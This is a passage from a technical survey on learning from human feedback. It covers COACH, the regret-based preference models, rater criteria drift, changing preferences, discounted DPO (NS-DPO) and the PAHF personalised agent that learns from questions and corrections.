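The robot trials are more a demonstration than a fair comparison, because the only trainer had helped design COACH and used the strategies it was built for. Arumugam and colleagues ran a somewhat broader test in the video game Minecraft with Deep COACH, a version that uses a neural network as its policy and takes the screen images as input. Two of the researchers trained it to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 pieces of feedback.

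A neural-network version of TAMER also learned to reach the block within a few attempts, though it needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour started to change. On patrol it kept stopping, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH sometimes wandered into the middle of the room, but it nearly always corrected itself. The original COACH, which had a simpler policy, sometimes got stuck repeating one action whatever feedback it received. Both trainers gave less feedback as Deep COACH improved, but they knew how the algorithm worked, so this is weak evidence of what lay trainers would do. Arumugam and colleagues left that question to later work.

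### People also use rewards to give instructions

Most of the people who taught Sophie to bake had not designed anything like her, though on average they rated their machine learning experience at 3.7 out of 7. They could click on an object to attach a reward to it. The instructions described rewards as feedback, yet many people used them to tell Sophie what to do next. When she was facing the shelf, 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on it. The task did not involve leaving these on the shelf, so Thomaz and colleagues interpret the reward as a suggestion to pick one up.

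If Sophie has just put down the eggs and the trainer clicks on the bowl as a suggestion, COACH and TAMER would both treat the click as feedback on putting down the eggs. A separate way to give suggestions would avoid this confusion and would also let trainers show a learner an action it has never tried.

The participants also gave feedback more often as training went on, whereas feedback in the advantage model fades as the learner improves. In interviews, some said they gave more rewards once they realised the rewards were working. This took a while because Sophie used a standard learning algorithm, and her progress showed mainly when she started over after a failure. How often people give feedback therefore seems to depend on whether they think the learner is responding, as well as on how good it already is. A software error cut four people's sessions short, so some of the analysis covers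 only 13 people.

Two other algorithms, Policy Shaping and SABL, treat feedback as evidence about which action is right. Each judgment shifts the odds according to the trainer's accuracy, as in Dawid and Skene's method. If a trainer is right 80% of the time and the odds start even, three "goods" and one "bad" give odds of 16 to 1 that the action is right. SABL also estimates how often a trainer gives praise or criticism, so it can learn from silence. Silence is evidence that the action was right if the trainer withholds praise more often than criticism, and evidence that it was wrong if the reverse is true.

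Treating feedback as evidence avoids TAMER's problem with faint praise, since a small reward still counts in the action's favour. However, MacGlashan and colleagues point out that both algorithms assume the trainer's feedback does not depend on the learner's current policy. If a trainer praises a detour ten times while the dog is still performing badly, these methods assign a probability close to 1 that the detour is right. The trainer then has to criticise it about ten times to bring the odds back to even.

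### Regret: comparing behaviour with the best possible

Comparisons of longer clips raise a similar question about what people are judging. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward, known as its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible, which they call regret. If $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the values under an optimal policy, then

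$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of preferring A to B as $\sigma(\text{regret}_B-\text{regret}_A)$.

Suppose a vehicle gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50-50 split. The first clip has no regret, but the second has a regret of 4, because the vehicle has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

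Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people on Mechanical Turk, who had first learned the rewards in a delivery game. On held-out comparisons, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model therefore typically gave about 57% probability to the person's choice, and partial return gave 54%, so neither explained most of the variation. With small sets of comparisons, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often, but with about 180 comparisons or more, both models always produced them.

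The regret model also avoids a problem related to positive reward cycles. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so when clips are of equal length, the partial-return model can't determine whether the reward for each step is −1 or +1. In a task that ends at a goal, a learner that receives −1 per step will hurry to the goal, while one that receives +1 will avoid it forever. Knox and colleagues suggest that this problem partly explains why researchers often force every episode to have the same length. They prove that the regret model, given unlimited comparisons made according to regret, recovers a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

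*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens if people judge by regret but developers fit the usual partial-return model. The fitted "reward" is then an estimate of the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. An exact estimate would do no harm, because always taking the best action would earn a total of 0 and any mistake would make the total negative. But the comparisons leave open what constant is added to every value. If the estimate is +0.1 for each of the best actions instead of 0, a learner can earn more by delaying the end of the task.

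Unlike the advantage in COACH, regret compares an action with the best possible policy, whatever the learner usually does. In the three-action example, the middle action always has a regret of 5, so its label is fixed and supervised learning can work. The regret model therefore cannot explain why people praised the dog's detour in one group and punished it in another. It also requires people to recognise good behaviour, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge non-experts are less likely to do.

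### Changing the question, and training language models

Developers can also try to get people to judge the way the algorithm assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Showing people each path's regret moved their choices closer to the regret model, and showing them partial return moved their choices closer to the partial return model, even though nobody told them to use the numbers. In practice, developers don't know the true rewards, so they couldn't display these figures. Teaching people to calculate one quantity or the other also worked, with ten people in each group. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect only in some cases.

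When people learned a method in the delivery game and then judged paths in a spaceship game, those who had learned partial return still moved towards it, but those who had learned regret did not move towards regret. The regret group also reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that they were tired. Bringing people's judgements closer to a model did not always help the learner. Comparisons from people trained in regret produced better policies than those from untrained people, but training in partial return led to comparatively poor ones.

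Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models compares single responses. Each response counts as one step with nothing after it, so partial return and regret give the same answer. The two could differ if people compared parts of longer tasks. Suppose that after an hour, one coding agent has passed three more tests, while another has passed fewer but left the program in much better shape. Partial return counts only the tests each agent has passed so far, while regret also counts the state of its program. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to be useful for such tasks, but their experiments used only grid worlds.

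In studies by Treiman and colleagues, people changed their answers when they believed they were training a learning system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Chatbot users might do something similar. If a chatbot fixes a bug on its fourth attempt with clumsy code, a thumbs-up may mean "better than the last three", and the same code on the first attempt might have earned a thumbs-down. A reward model that is given only the request and the code can't distinguish these cases. Developers could include the earlier attempts in its input, or show users two fixes side by side so that they judge both by the same standard.

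## How do people's judgements change over time?

Even someone who compares two outputs side by side may choose differently six months later. There are four main reasons for this, apart from carelessness:

- Raters revise their standards as they see more examples.
- People find out what they like by trying things.
- Preferences depend on the situation, such as the person's mood or what others are doing.
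- The group of people giving feedback changes.

An AI system can also change its users' preferences, which is the subject of a later section.

### Standards that form during rating

*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) uses "concept evolution" to mean changes in a person's idea of the category they are labelling. Someone sorting web pages into "travel" and "not travel" may not think about whether a page selling suitcases counts as travel until they see one. By then they may have labelled fifty pages by a vaguer rule.

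*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports an experiment on how often people change their labels. Nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave a page the same label 81.7% of the time, so a typical person changed about 37 labels.

Random slips could also produce 37 changes, but then about as many pages should move into the category as out of it. A test of symmetry checks this. With two labels, if $b$ pages move in and $c$ pages move out, the test statistic is

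$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If 20 pages move in and 17 move out, the statistic is 0.24, which could easily happen by chance. If 27 move in and 10 move out, it is 7.8, which would happen by chance about once in 200 tries. For six of the nine people, the changes were too lopsided to be chance. The test can miss real changes, because someone who starts counting suitcase pages and stops counting airline pages may move about as many pages in as out.

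Nine people is a small sample, but they knew better than most raters why consistent labels matter. Because the experiment had only one gap, it can't show whether their standards changed during the first 200 pages or over the following month.

Kulesza and colleagues' remedy is to let people sort doubtful cases into groups. In Amershi's example, someone labelling pages about cats can put lions in one tagged group and cat posters in another, then move a whole group from "cat" to "not cat" if they decide it doesn't belong. People who labelled this way revised more of their labels and were more consistent.

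Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found something similar when people graded a language model's outputs (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024). Nine practitioners used a tool that writes automatic checks and keeps the ones that best match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. The outputs were 100 lists of entities, such as companies, that a model had extracted from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out those criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

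Five of the nine people wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two people at first rejected any list containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the lists varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. A list with four proper nouns out of five would therefore fail early in the session and pass later.

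One participant twice gave an output a bad grade without thinking it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Consistent labels therefore do not prove that a rater's standard is stable, since the rater may be following a rule they no longer believe in.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle after an hour or two of grading, because their participants were adapting the criteria to the model's behaviour, and a new model or a reworded prompt would produce different outputs to adapt to. They compare this to teachers who update a grading rubric as they find common errors. The study did not test this, since the sessions were short and everyone worked on the same task. If they are right, a developer who replaces the model may also need to ask raters to reconsider their old labels.

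Once raters have refined a standard, they would usually no longer agree with their own early labels. Developers can let them go back and regrade, which several of the practitioners wanted to do, or treat the first few dozen labels as practice.

### Finding out what one likes

In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) give the example of a listener who doesn't know how much they enjoy a genre of music until they try it. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their actions. Standard methods assume that the person's policy is fixed and close to optimal. In these methods, the probability of each action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value and a higher $\beta$ means the person chooses the best action more reliably.

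Giles and Chan replace this with a demonstrator who has to learn the values. Their estimates $\hat Q$ all start at zero, and after each attempt they update the estimate for every action they took:

$$\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow\frac{N}{N+1}\,\hat Q(s,a)+\frac{1}{N+1}\,y$$

Here $y$ is how well the action turned out this time and $N$ is the number of times the demonstrator has tried it, so the estimate is a running average. They choose actions by the same formula as before, with $\hat Q$ in place of $Q$.

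An observer who knows this can infer the reward function as follows:

1. Set up one simulated learner for each reward function that the person might have.
2. Watch the person make an attempt, and calculate how likely each simulated learner was to act that way.
3. Raise the probability of the reward functions that predicted the behaviour well and lower the others.
4. Let each simulated learner update its estimates from what happened, scored by its own reward function, and return to step 2.

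Giles and Chan illustrate this with a choice between two actions. Suppose a vending machine has one button that usually gives an apple and another that usually gives a banana, but the machine gives the wrong fruit with probability $\varepsilon$. Maya gets a reward of +1 for the fruit she prefers and −1 for the other, and $\beta$ is 2. An observer watches her press a button twice and sees which fruit comes out each time.

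If Maya already knows the machine and it never errs, she presses the button for her favourite fruit 98% of the time. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, the buttons make little difference to what she gets, so she presses that button only 69% of the time. Her second press doesn't improve the observer's chance of guessing right, because it either agrees with the first or cancels it out. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the observer learns nothing from her choices.

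If Maya has never used the machine, her first press is random. She then presses the same button again 88% of the time if she likes the fruit that comes out, and 12% of the time if she dislikes it. The observer can therefore identify her favourite with 88% accuracy, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. An experienced user's presses reveal more than a newcomer's if the machine is reliable, and less if it is not.

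Giles and Chan also built a small task with four possible reward functions, all of which lead a fixed, near-optimal demonstrator to behave the same way. The observer learned nothing about which reward function was correct from watching that demonstrator, but became almost certain after watching a learner with a high $\beta$.

The benefit disappears if the observer mistakes a learner for a fixed, near-optimal demonstrator. In a simulated five-by-five grid, two squares gave rewards of 0 to 4 each, and the observer started by giving each of the 25 possible combinations a probability of 4%. After 181 demonstrations from a learner, an observer who made this mistake gave the true combination a probability barely above 4%. The earliest demonstrations were the most misleading. A learner may walk past a square worth 4 because it hasn't discovered the reward yet, but the observer takes this as evidence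 that the square is worth little.

Treating a fixed demonstrator as a learner was about as harmful as treating a learner as fixed. Getting the details of the learning process wrong usually did less harm. For one type of learner, the observer still gave the true combination a probability of at least 20% under most of the learning rules Giles and Chan tried.

They see these results as a reason to let people practise before data collection begins, as researchers often do. But this leaves out the period when changes in people's behaviour are most informative. In randomly generated tasks, a single demonstration from a learner was less informative than one from a fixed demonstrator, but 200 from a learner were more informative in total. The fixed demonstrator kept showing the same near-optimal behaviour, while the learner reacted to many different outcomes.

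All the demonstrators were programs, and the observer always knew the correct $\beta$. Giles and Chan leave it to later work to test whether people learn in a way that fits the model. The model covers only people whose reward function stays the same while they discover what gives them reward. Describing someone who comes to love a genre they used to dislike requires a different model.

### Moods and other people's behaviour

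Some preference changes reverse within minutes. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis on teaching robots through comparisons, Bıyık (2022) gives the example of a driver who gets impatient behind a slow car and makes manoeuvres they would normally avoid. While impatient, the driver cares more about speed and less about the risk of a collision.

Bıyık represents this with a small number of preference modes, or moods, each with its own reward function. What the person has just experienced can make them switch. If $\xi$ is that experience, the probability of going from mode $m$ to mode $m'$ is

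$$P(m\to m')=\frac{G_{mm'}\,e^{u_{m'}(\xi)}}{\sum_{k}G_{mk}\,e^{u_k(\xi)}}$$

where $u_{m'}(\xi)$ is how well mode $m'$ would have served the person in that situation, and $G_{mm'}$ is their general tendency to make that switch. Suppose another car cuts in front of a calm driver, who thinks that a more aggressive driver would have kept the gap closed. If this gives the aggressive mode an advantage of 1 in $u$ and the driver has no general tendency either way, they turn aggressive with a probability of 73%. If they normally stay calm 80% of the time, the probability is 40%.

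A single reward function averages over a driver's calm and aggressive moods, just as it averages over old and new labels when preferences drift. If the driver prefers to let other cars merge 90% of the time when calm and 20% of the time when aggressive, and is in each mood equally often, the fitted model puts the preference at about 55%, which is close to indifference. Averaging can also be dangerous, because timid and aggressive driving may each avoid an accident that a style in between would cause.

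Collecting more pairwise comparisons does not necessarily reveal the moods. Suppose a person ranks three options in the order A, B, C in one mood and C, B, A in the other. If the moods are equally common, every pair comes out 50-50. But every pair also comes out 50-50 for someone who switches between B, A, C and C, A, B. Asking for full rankings distinguishes the two people, because the first always puts B in the middle and the second always puts A there.

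Bıyık also proposes a way to learn what triggers the switches. The person watches a driving scene that sets their mood, chooses between two ways the scene could continue, and then chooses again between continuations of the one they picked. The order of events helps explain changes of preference that would look random in separate comparisons. The designer must still choose the number of modes, and the model assumes that the next mood depends only on the current one and the latest scene. That assumption may fail for a driver who is late for work and stays impatient however considerate the other drivers are.

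### A changing group of raters

The average judgement can also change even if no individual's judgement does. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) point out in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a population's preferences may shift with its culture, expertise or experience with the system, and that new raters may have preferences unlike any in the training data.

Suppose beginners prefer a long explanation to a short one 80% of the time, while experienced users prefer it 30% of the time. When a product launches, 80% of the feedback comes from beginners, so the long explanation wins 70% of comparisons. A year later, only 30% of the feedback comes from beginners, and the long explanation wins 45%. A reward model trained on the new data would rank the short explanation higher, even though neither group's preferences have changed.

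Sun and colleagues assume such shifts and do not measure them, but Jha's comparison of crowd workers with experts shows that the choice of raters matters. If developers record who gave each label, they can follow the same people over time or calculate each group's preference separately. Here they would find that beginners were still at 80% and experienced users at 30%, and that the product needed two styles of explanation.

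### Telling drift from noise

Developers can test whether a person's preferences are drifting by showing them the same comparison again after different lengths of time. Drift causes more disagreement between the person's answers as the gap grows, whereas random error causes as much disagreement after a day as after a year.

Suppose that at any moment a person has a favourite in each pair and reports it correctly with probability $p$. Let $c(t)$ be the probability that the favourite differs between two occasions a time $t$ apart. The probability that their two answers disagree is then

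$$d(t)=2p(1-p)+(2p-1)^2\,c(t)$$

The first term is the disagreement from random error alone, and only the second depends on the gap. The table applies the formula to three imaginary raters:

- Noor has settled favourites but reports them correctly only 80% of the time.
- Max reports his favourites correctly 90% of the time, but on 40% of pairs his favourite depends on which of two moods he is in. Each mood is equally common and lasts a few hours.
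- Dana also reports her favourites correctly 90% of the time, but each month she changes her mind about 5% of the pairs.

| Time between answers | Noor (noise) | Max (moods) | Dana (drift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 32% | 18% | 18% |
| 1 day | 32% | 31% | 18% |
| 1 month | 32% | 31% | 21% |
| 6 months | 32% | 31% | 33% |
| 12 months | 32% | 31% | 41% |

A single repeat after six months would make all three look alike, but their labels need different treatment. Collecting more labels would help with Noor. Max's labels need to be stored with a record of his situation, and Dana's old labels need to count for less than her new ones. The next section covers algorithms that give older labels less weight.

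The ten people who rejudged ChatGPT's answers after three days changed 32% of their verdicts. Errors like Noor's or moods like Max's could explain that figure, but drift as slow as Dana's would barely show in that time. Having people judge the answers again after ten minutes could have helped distinguish noise from moods, and doing so after several months could have revealed drift.

Detecting differences this small takes a fair amount of data. An 80% chance of detecting the rise in Dana's disagreement between one month and six months requires about 220 repeated pairs at each interval. Four intervals would need 880 extra labels, about 2% of a dataset with 40,000 comparisons.

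When people judge the same pair again after ten minutes, they may remember their first answer and repeat it, which lowers disagreement at short gaps and makes noise look like drift. Developers can make this less likely by putting other comparisons in between and swapping the positions of the two answers. They should also choose the repeated pairs at random, since pairs that someone has flagged as doubtful will show more disagreement than the rest. If people who lose interest stop taking part, the long gaps will include only those who stayed, so developers need to compare each person's long-gap answers with that same person's short-gap answers.

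A rater who returns after six months may also have rated thousands of other outputs in the meantime, and that experience, rather than the passage of time, may have changed their standards. Developers can separate these effects by giving some raters plenty of work between the repeats and others none. Even then, growing disagreement shows only that something lasting has changed. The person may want something different or may have refined their idea of what the question means, so it helps to ask them about a few of the pairs on which they changed their answer.

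To run this test on an existing dataset, a researcher needs a code for each rater, the date of each label, and repeat judgements of the same pairs by the same person after at least two different gaps. MultiPref's labels for each pair come from different people. In the ChatGPT study, the same people answered twice, but with only one gap, of three days. Kulesza and colleagues' experiment also had only one gap, of four weeks, and its participants sorted pages into categories instead of comparing AI outputs.

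## How can a learner keep up with preferences that move?

When preferences drift, old labels still reduce random error by adding data, but they may record preferences that people no longer have.

Suppose 50 users a week compare answers A and B, and the share who prefer A falls by one percentage point a week. A developer estimates the current share by averaging the labels from the last few weeks. The table shows the typical error in percentage points, assuming the share is near 50%. The last column combines the other two by adding their squares and taking the square root.

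| Weeks of labels | Random error | Error from old labels | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 0 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| 52 | 1.0 | 25.5 | 25.5 |

Five weeks of history is best here. If the share fell by only 0.1 points a week, about 22 weeks would be best, with a combined error of 1.8 points. The right amount of history therefore depends on how fast preferences are changing, which the developer usually doesn't know.

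### Windows, discounts and restarts

A sliding window, such as an average over the last few weeks of labels, gives recent labels full weight and older labels none. Exponential discounting instead reduces the weight gradually as the label ages. A label that is $a$ steps old gets weight $\gamma^a$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, the weight halves about every 13.5 steps.

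Discounting can also save storage. To keep a discounted average, a program needs only the weighted sum of the labels and the sum of the weights. At each step it multiplies both by 0.95, then adds the new label to the first and 1 to the second, so it can discard the old labels. A sliding-window average requires storing every label in the window so that the program can subtract each one when it leaves the window.

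The learner can restart, discarding everything it has estimated, either on a schedule or when it detects a change. Detection works well for large, sudden changes. If the share who prefer A falls from 80% to 30%, a week of 50 labels makes the change obvious. A fall from 55% to 50% takes about 780 labels to detect with 80% probability, or nearly 16 weeks at the same rate.

### How far preferences move, and what it costs

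Most of the theory behind these methods comes from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees the reward for that action only. A chatbot that shows one reply and gets one rating is in this position. Lee and Oh (2026), in *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent*, describe two standard measures of how much the target moves. If $\theta_t$ is the list of numbers that determines people's preferences at time $t$, the path length is the total distance it travels:

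$$P_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rVert$$

An upper limit on this total, the path length, is called a variation budget. The other measure is the number of times $\theta_t$ changes, regardless of size. If someone's liking for short answers goes from 0 to 1 in a single jump, the path length is 1 and there is one change. If it gets there in 100 small steps, the path length is still 1, but there are 100 changes. If it goes from 0 to 1 and back ten times with their mood, the path length is 20, even though it ends where it started.

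Researchers judge a learner by its dynamic regret, which is the reward it loses compared with choosing the best action at every moment. Suppose a user likes formal replies for 50 days and casual ones for the next 50, and each day's reply earns a reward of 1 if it is in the right style. A chatbot that always replies formally earns 50, as much as any chatbot that sticks to one style, but its dynamic regret is 50. One that switches to casual replies five days late has a dynamic regret of 5.

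For gradual drift, the best achievable guarantee grows in proportion to $P_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Dividing by the number of rounds gives an average loss per round of

$$\left(\frac{P_T}{T}\right)^{1/3}$$

The fraction is the average distance that preferences move per round. If they keep moving at the same speed, the average loss does not shrink however long the learner runs. Drift has to be eight times slower to halve the loss. In the example with weekly labels, drift that was ten times slower roughly halved the error.

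MASTER, an algorithm that detects changes and restarts, has this guarantee only when the set of possible actions stays the same, whereas a chatbot's possible replies change with every prompt. The best guarantees that Lee and Oh list for discounting are weaker, with an average loss per round of $(P_T/T)^{1/4}$. Most of these methods also store past observations and repeatedly refit the model to them. Lee and Oh achieve the same rate with a discounted running summary, much like the two sums above, so each update takes the same time and memory however long the learner has been running.

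### Discounting old comparisons in DPO

Son and colleagues apply discounting to direct preference optimization. Their method, NS-DPO (non-stationary DPO), starts from a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the reward depends on the date:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B\text{ at time }t)=\sigma\big(r(x,A,t)-r(x,B,t)\big)$$

They do not try to model how the reward changes. They want only the reward at the present time $T$, so they fit a single policy to all the comparisons and discount the older ones:

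$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NS}}=-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma(h_i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the date of comparison $i$, and $h_i$ is the quantity inside the sigmoid in ordinary DPO, which measures how strongly the policy favours the preferred response. The discount scales each comparison's effect on the policy, and setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. The change takes about one line of code, but every comparison needs a date.

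Suppose a dataset has equally many comparisons from each of 100 time steps. Until step 80, 80% of people preferred answer A to answer B, and from step 81 only 30% do. With no discount, the new comparisons have 20% of the weight. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, their share is

$$\frac{1-0.95^{20}}{1-0.95^{100}}\approx 65\%$$

The table shows the effects of other discounts. The last column gives the number of equally weighted steps that would leave the same amount of random error.

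| Discount $\gamma$ | Weight on new comparisons | Estimated share preferring A (now 30%) | Equivalent steps of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 20% | 70% | 100 |
| 0.99 | 29% | 66% | 92 |
| 0.95 | 65% | 48% | 39 |
| 0.90 | 88% | 36% | 19 |
| 0.80 | 99% | 31% | 9 |

A discount of 0.95 is just enough to reverse the conclusion. A stronger discount brings the estimate closer to 30% but leaves less data to average. A sliding window of exactly 20 steps would do better than any of these if the developer knew when the change happened.

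#### What the theory guarantees

Son and colleagues measure regret as the difference in average reward, under today's preferences, between the policy they train and the best policy. For a simple class of policies with $d$ adjustable parameters, they show that with $n$ comparisons and a variation budget of $B_T$, regret is at most of the order

$$d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$$

Methods that assume a fixed target have bounds of order $n^{-1/2}$, so four times as much data halves them. Halving the bound for NS-DPO takes 16 times as much data.

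This does not prove that drift makes learning that much harder, because both rates are upper limits. Chowdhury and colleagues' method for randomly flipped labels also has a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, even though preferences in their setting don't change.

The bound also assumes that each time step supplies a limited number of comparisons, so $n$ grows only with time. If preferences keep moving at a steady speed, $B_T$ grows along with $n$, and the bound gets larger. The real error would more likely level off, as it does with a well-chosen window, but the theorem doesn't establish this. The theorem is useful mainly when preferences move a limited distance in total.

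To get this guarantee, a developer has to set the discount to

$$\gamma=1-\sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}$$

Calculating the discount requires knowing the variation budget, the total distance preferences will move, in advance. In Son and colleagues' artificial test, eight parameters moved a total distance of about 3.1 over 100 steps, which gives a discount of about 0.94. Nobody can calculate this distance for a real group of users before measuring their preferences. The exact discount mattered little in this test, since final accuracy was about the same for every discount from 0.5 to 0.9. One likely reason is that preferences stopped moving after step 66, so the last third of the data was up to date.

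In the same test, NS-DPO and a sliding window both predicted current preferences much better than ordinary DPO. The first two reached similar accuracy, but NS-DPO needed fewer training steps, even when the window had the ideal length.

#### Tests on a language model

Son and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on three kinds of data with artificial drift. They measured how often the model ranked pairs of responses according to the newest preferences. Guessing would score 50%.

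In one dataset of survey questions about global issues, the preferred answers shifted gradually over 100 time steps from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO scored above 60%, while methods without discounting scored about 55%. Adding the time step to each prompt so that ordinary DPO could learn the trend did not help noticeably. The model may have had trouble extrapolating, since the training data didn't include the test time step.

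In the other two datasets, the labels came from reward models. The first dataset switched between two general-purpose reward models, and the second switched from a helpfulness score to a safety score. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, NS-DPO led by as much as 20 points, because most of the training labels were out of date and ordinary DPO learned the old preferences. For example, if 90% of labels reverse at step 81, 72% of the training labels are out of date. If 70% reverse at step 51, only 35% are out of date. When there was no drift, NS-DPO did as well as ordinary DPO.

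In the test with helpfulness and safety, Son and colleagues set NS-DPO's discount with a formula that includes the date of the switch, which a developer would not know. For a switch at step 81, the formula gives a discount of about 0.76, which leaves less than 1% of the weight on comparisons from before the switch. For the survey questions and the switch between general-purpose reward models, they used a discount of 0.95 whatever the date of the switch, so those results are better evidence of what the method could do in practice.

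All of this drift was artificial. The tests replaced one country's survey opinions with another's or, in the other datasets, one program's scores with another's, so they didn't track anyone changing their mind. Reversing 90% of preferences at once is also far more extreme than the slow drift of someone who changes their mind about 5% of pairs a month. The tests show that discounting works when most old labels are wrong, but not how often that happens in real preference data.

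### Asking before acting, and taking corrections afterwards

NS-DPO produces a model that suits people's preferences when training ends. If those preferences change again, someone has to collect new comparisons and retrain the model. A personal assistant could instead learn from its user as it works.

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, present a system of this kind called PAHF, developed at Meta. It keeps a separate memory for each user, made up of short notes in plain English. The language model's parameters stay the same, and only the notes change. For each request, PAHF does the following:

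1. It searches the user's notes for any that are relevant.
2. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, it asks the user a question and saves the answer.
3. It acts.
4. If the user objects to the result, it saves the correction. A correction similar to an existing note updates that note, and otherwise it becomes a new one.

In Liang and colleagues' example, Kate asks for her favourite drink. The assistant has no notes about her, so it asks, and she says Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and it brings her a Coke. She explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, and it makes a note. On the third day it brings tea when she is sleepy, but she has switched to coffee, so she corrects it again. On both later days the assistant has a note that seems to answer the question, so it has no reason to ask.

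#### Why questions are not enough

Liang and colleagues sketch a proof that an assistant cannot rely on questions alone. Suppose its notes appear to settle every request, so it never asks, and the user's preferences change at some point. If the assistant also ignores corrections, it observes the same things whether or not the preferences have changed, so it can't respond to the change and keeps making mistakes on a fixed fraction of all its tasks. An assistant that updates its notes after its first mistake makes at most one mistake per change.

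If a preference changes halfway through 1,000 tasks that all depend on it, an assistant that ignores corrections makes 500 mistakes, while one that learns from the first correction makes only one.

Questions are still useful when the notes don't settle a request. If each question has $m$ equally informative answers, $k$ questions reduce the chance of a mistake to about $m^{-k}$. Two questions with three possible answers each would reduce it to about one in nine. With both kinds of feedback, the expected number of mistakes is of the order

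$$K+uT\,m^{-k}$$

where $K$ is the number of times preferences change, $T$ is the number of tasks and $u$ is the fraction of tasks that are ambiguous.

The argument relies on the optimistic assumption that users object to every mistake and name the right action each time. It also assumes that one correction fixes everything that changed, but someone who becomes a vegetarian may have to correct the assistant separately about lunch, groceries and restaurants.

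The argument also excludes the simple alternative of regular checks, because it allows the assistant to ask only when a request looks ambiguous. An assistant that asked every 50 tasks whether a noted preference still held could discover a change within 50 tasks without any corrections. But it would ask 20 questions per 1,000 tasks for each preference it checked, and most of them would annoy users whose preferences had not changed.

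#### The four-phase test

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF with simulated users in two settings. In the embodied task, a robot assistant had to choose the right object or put something in the right place in a home or office. The researchers gave the 40 users in this task tastes that common sense would not predict. In the shopping task, which had 20 users, the assistant chose one of three products, or none if every product had a feature the user would not accept.

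The experiment had four phases. The assistant first learned each user's preferences from feedback, and was then tested on new requests without feedback. After the users' preferences changed, the assistant repeated both phases. The table shows the percentage of test requests it handled correctly.

| Version | Embodied, before change | Embodied, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
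|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

(The paper's text gives 67.9% and 70.5% as results after the change, while its table of results lists them as results before it. The figures above follow that table.)

In the embodied task, the version that only asked questions fell to 35.7% after the change, while an assistant with no memory scored 44.8%. The question-only version's notes were out of date, but they stopped it from asking. The new preferences must have been easier to guess, because the assistant with no memory improved from 32.3% even though it can't learn. This makes the question-only version's fall worse than its score alone suggests.

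The shopping results fit the argument less well, since the version that only asked questions improved from 34.4% to 56.0% after preferences changed. The assistant without memory did not improve, so the new preferences weren't easier to guess. The first learning phase may have taught the assistant little about each product's many features, leaving it plenty to ask about in the second.

In both tasks, the system learned mostly from corrections. Adding questions raised test scores by 0.5 to 3.4 points. Questions had a larger effect early in learning, when they prevented mistakes that the corrections-only version had to make before anyone could correct it.

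In the embodied task, a language model played the users. In the shopping task, it answered questions, and a program then named the exact feature that made a product unacceptable. Real users often accept a poor result or complain without saying what they wanted. PAHF leaves its notes unchanged when a user says nothing, so a user who doesn't complain could keep getting the wrong drink.

### Learning from ratings alone

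A rating of two out of five takes less effort to give than a correction like "I drink coffee now", but it doesn't specify the new preference. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) shows how a system can follow a user's interests from ratings alone. The system, also called PREFER, summarises product reviews. It groups similar review sentences to find ten aspects of the products, such as packaging or fragrance, and describes each user by weights on those aspects that add up to 1. It picks review sentences that match the weights, a language model rewrites them as a summary, and the user rates the result.

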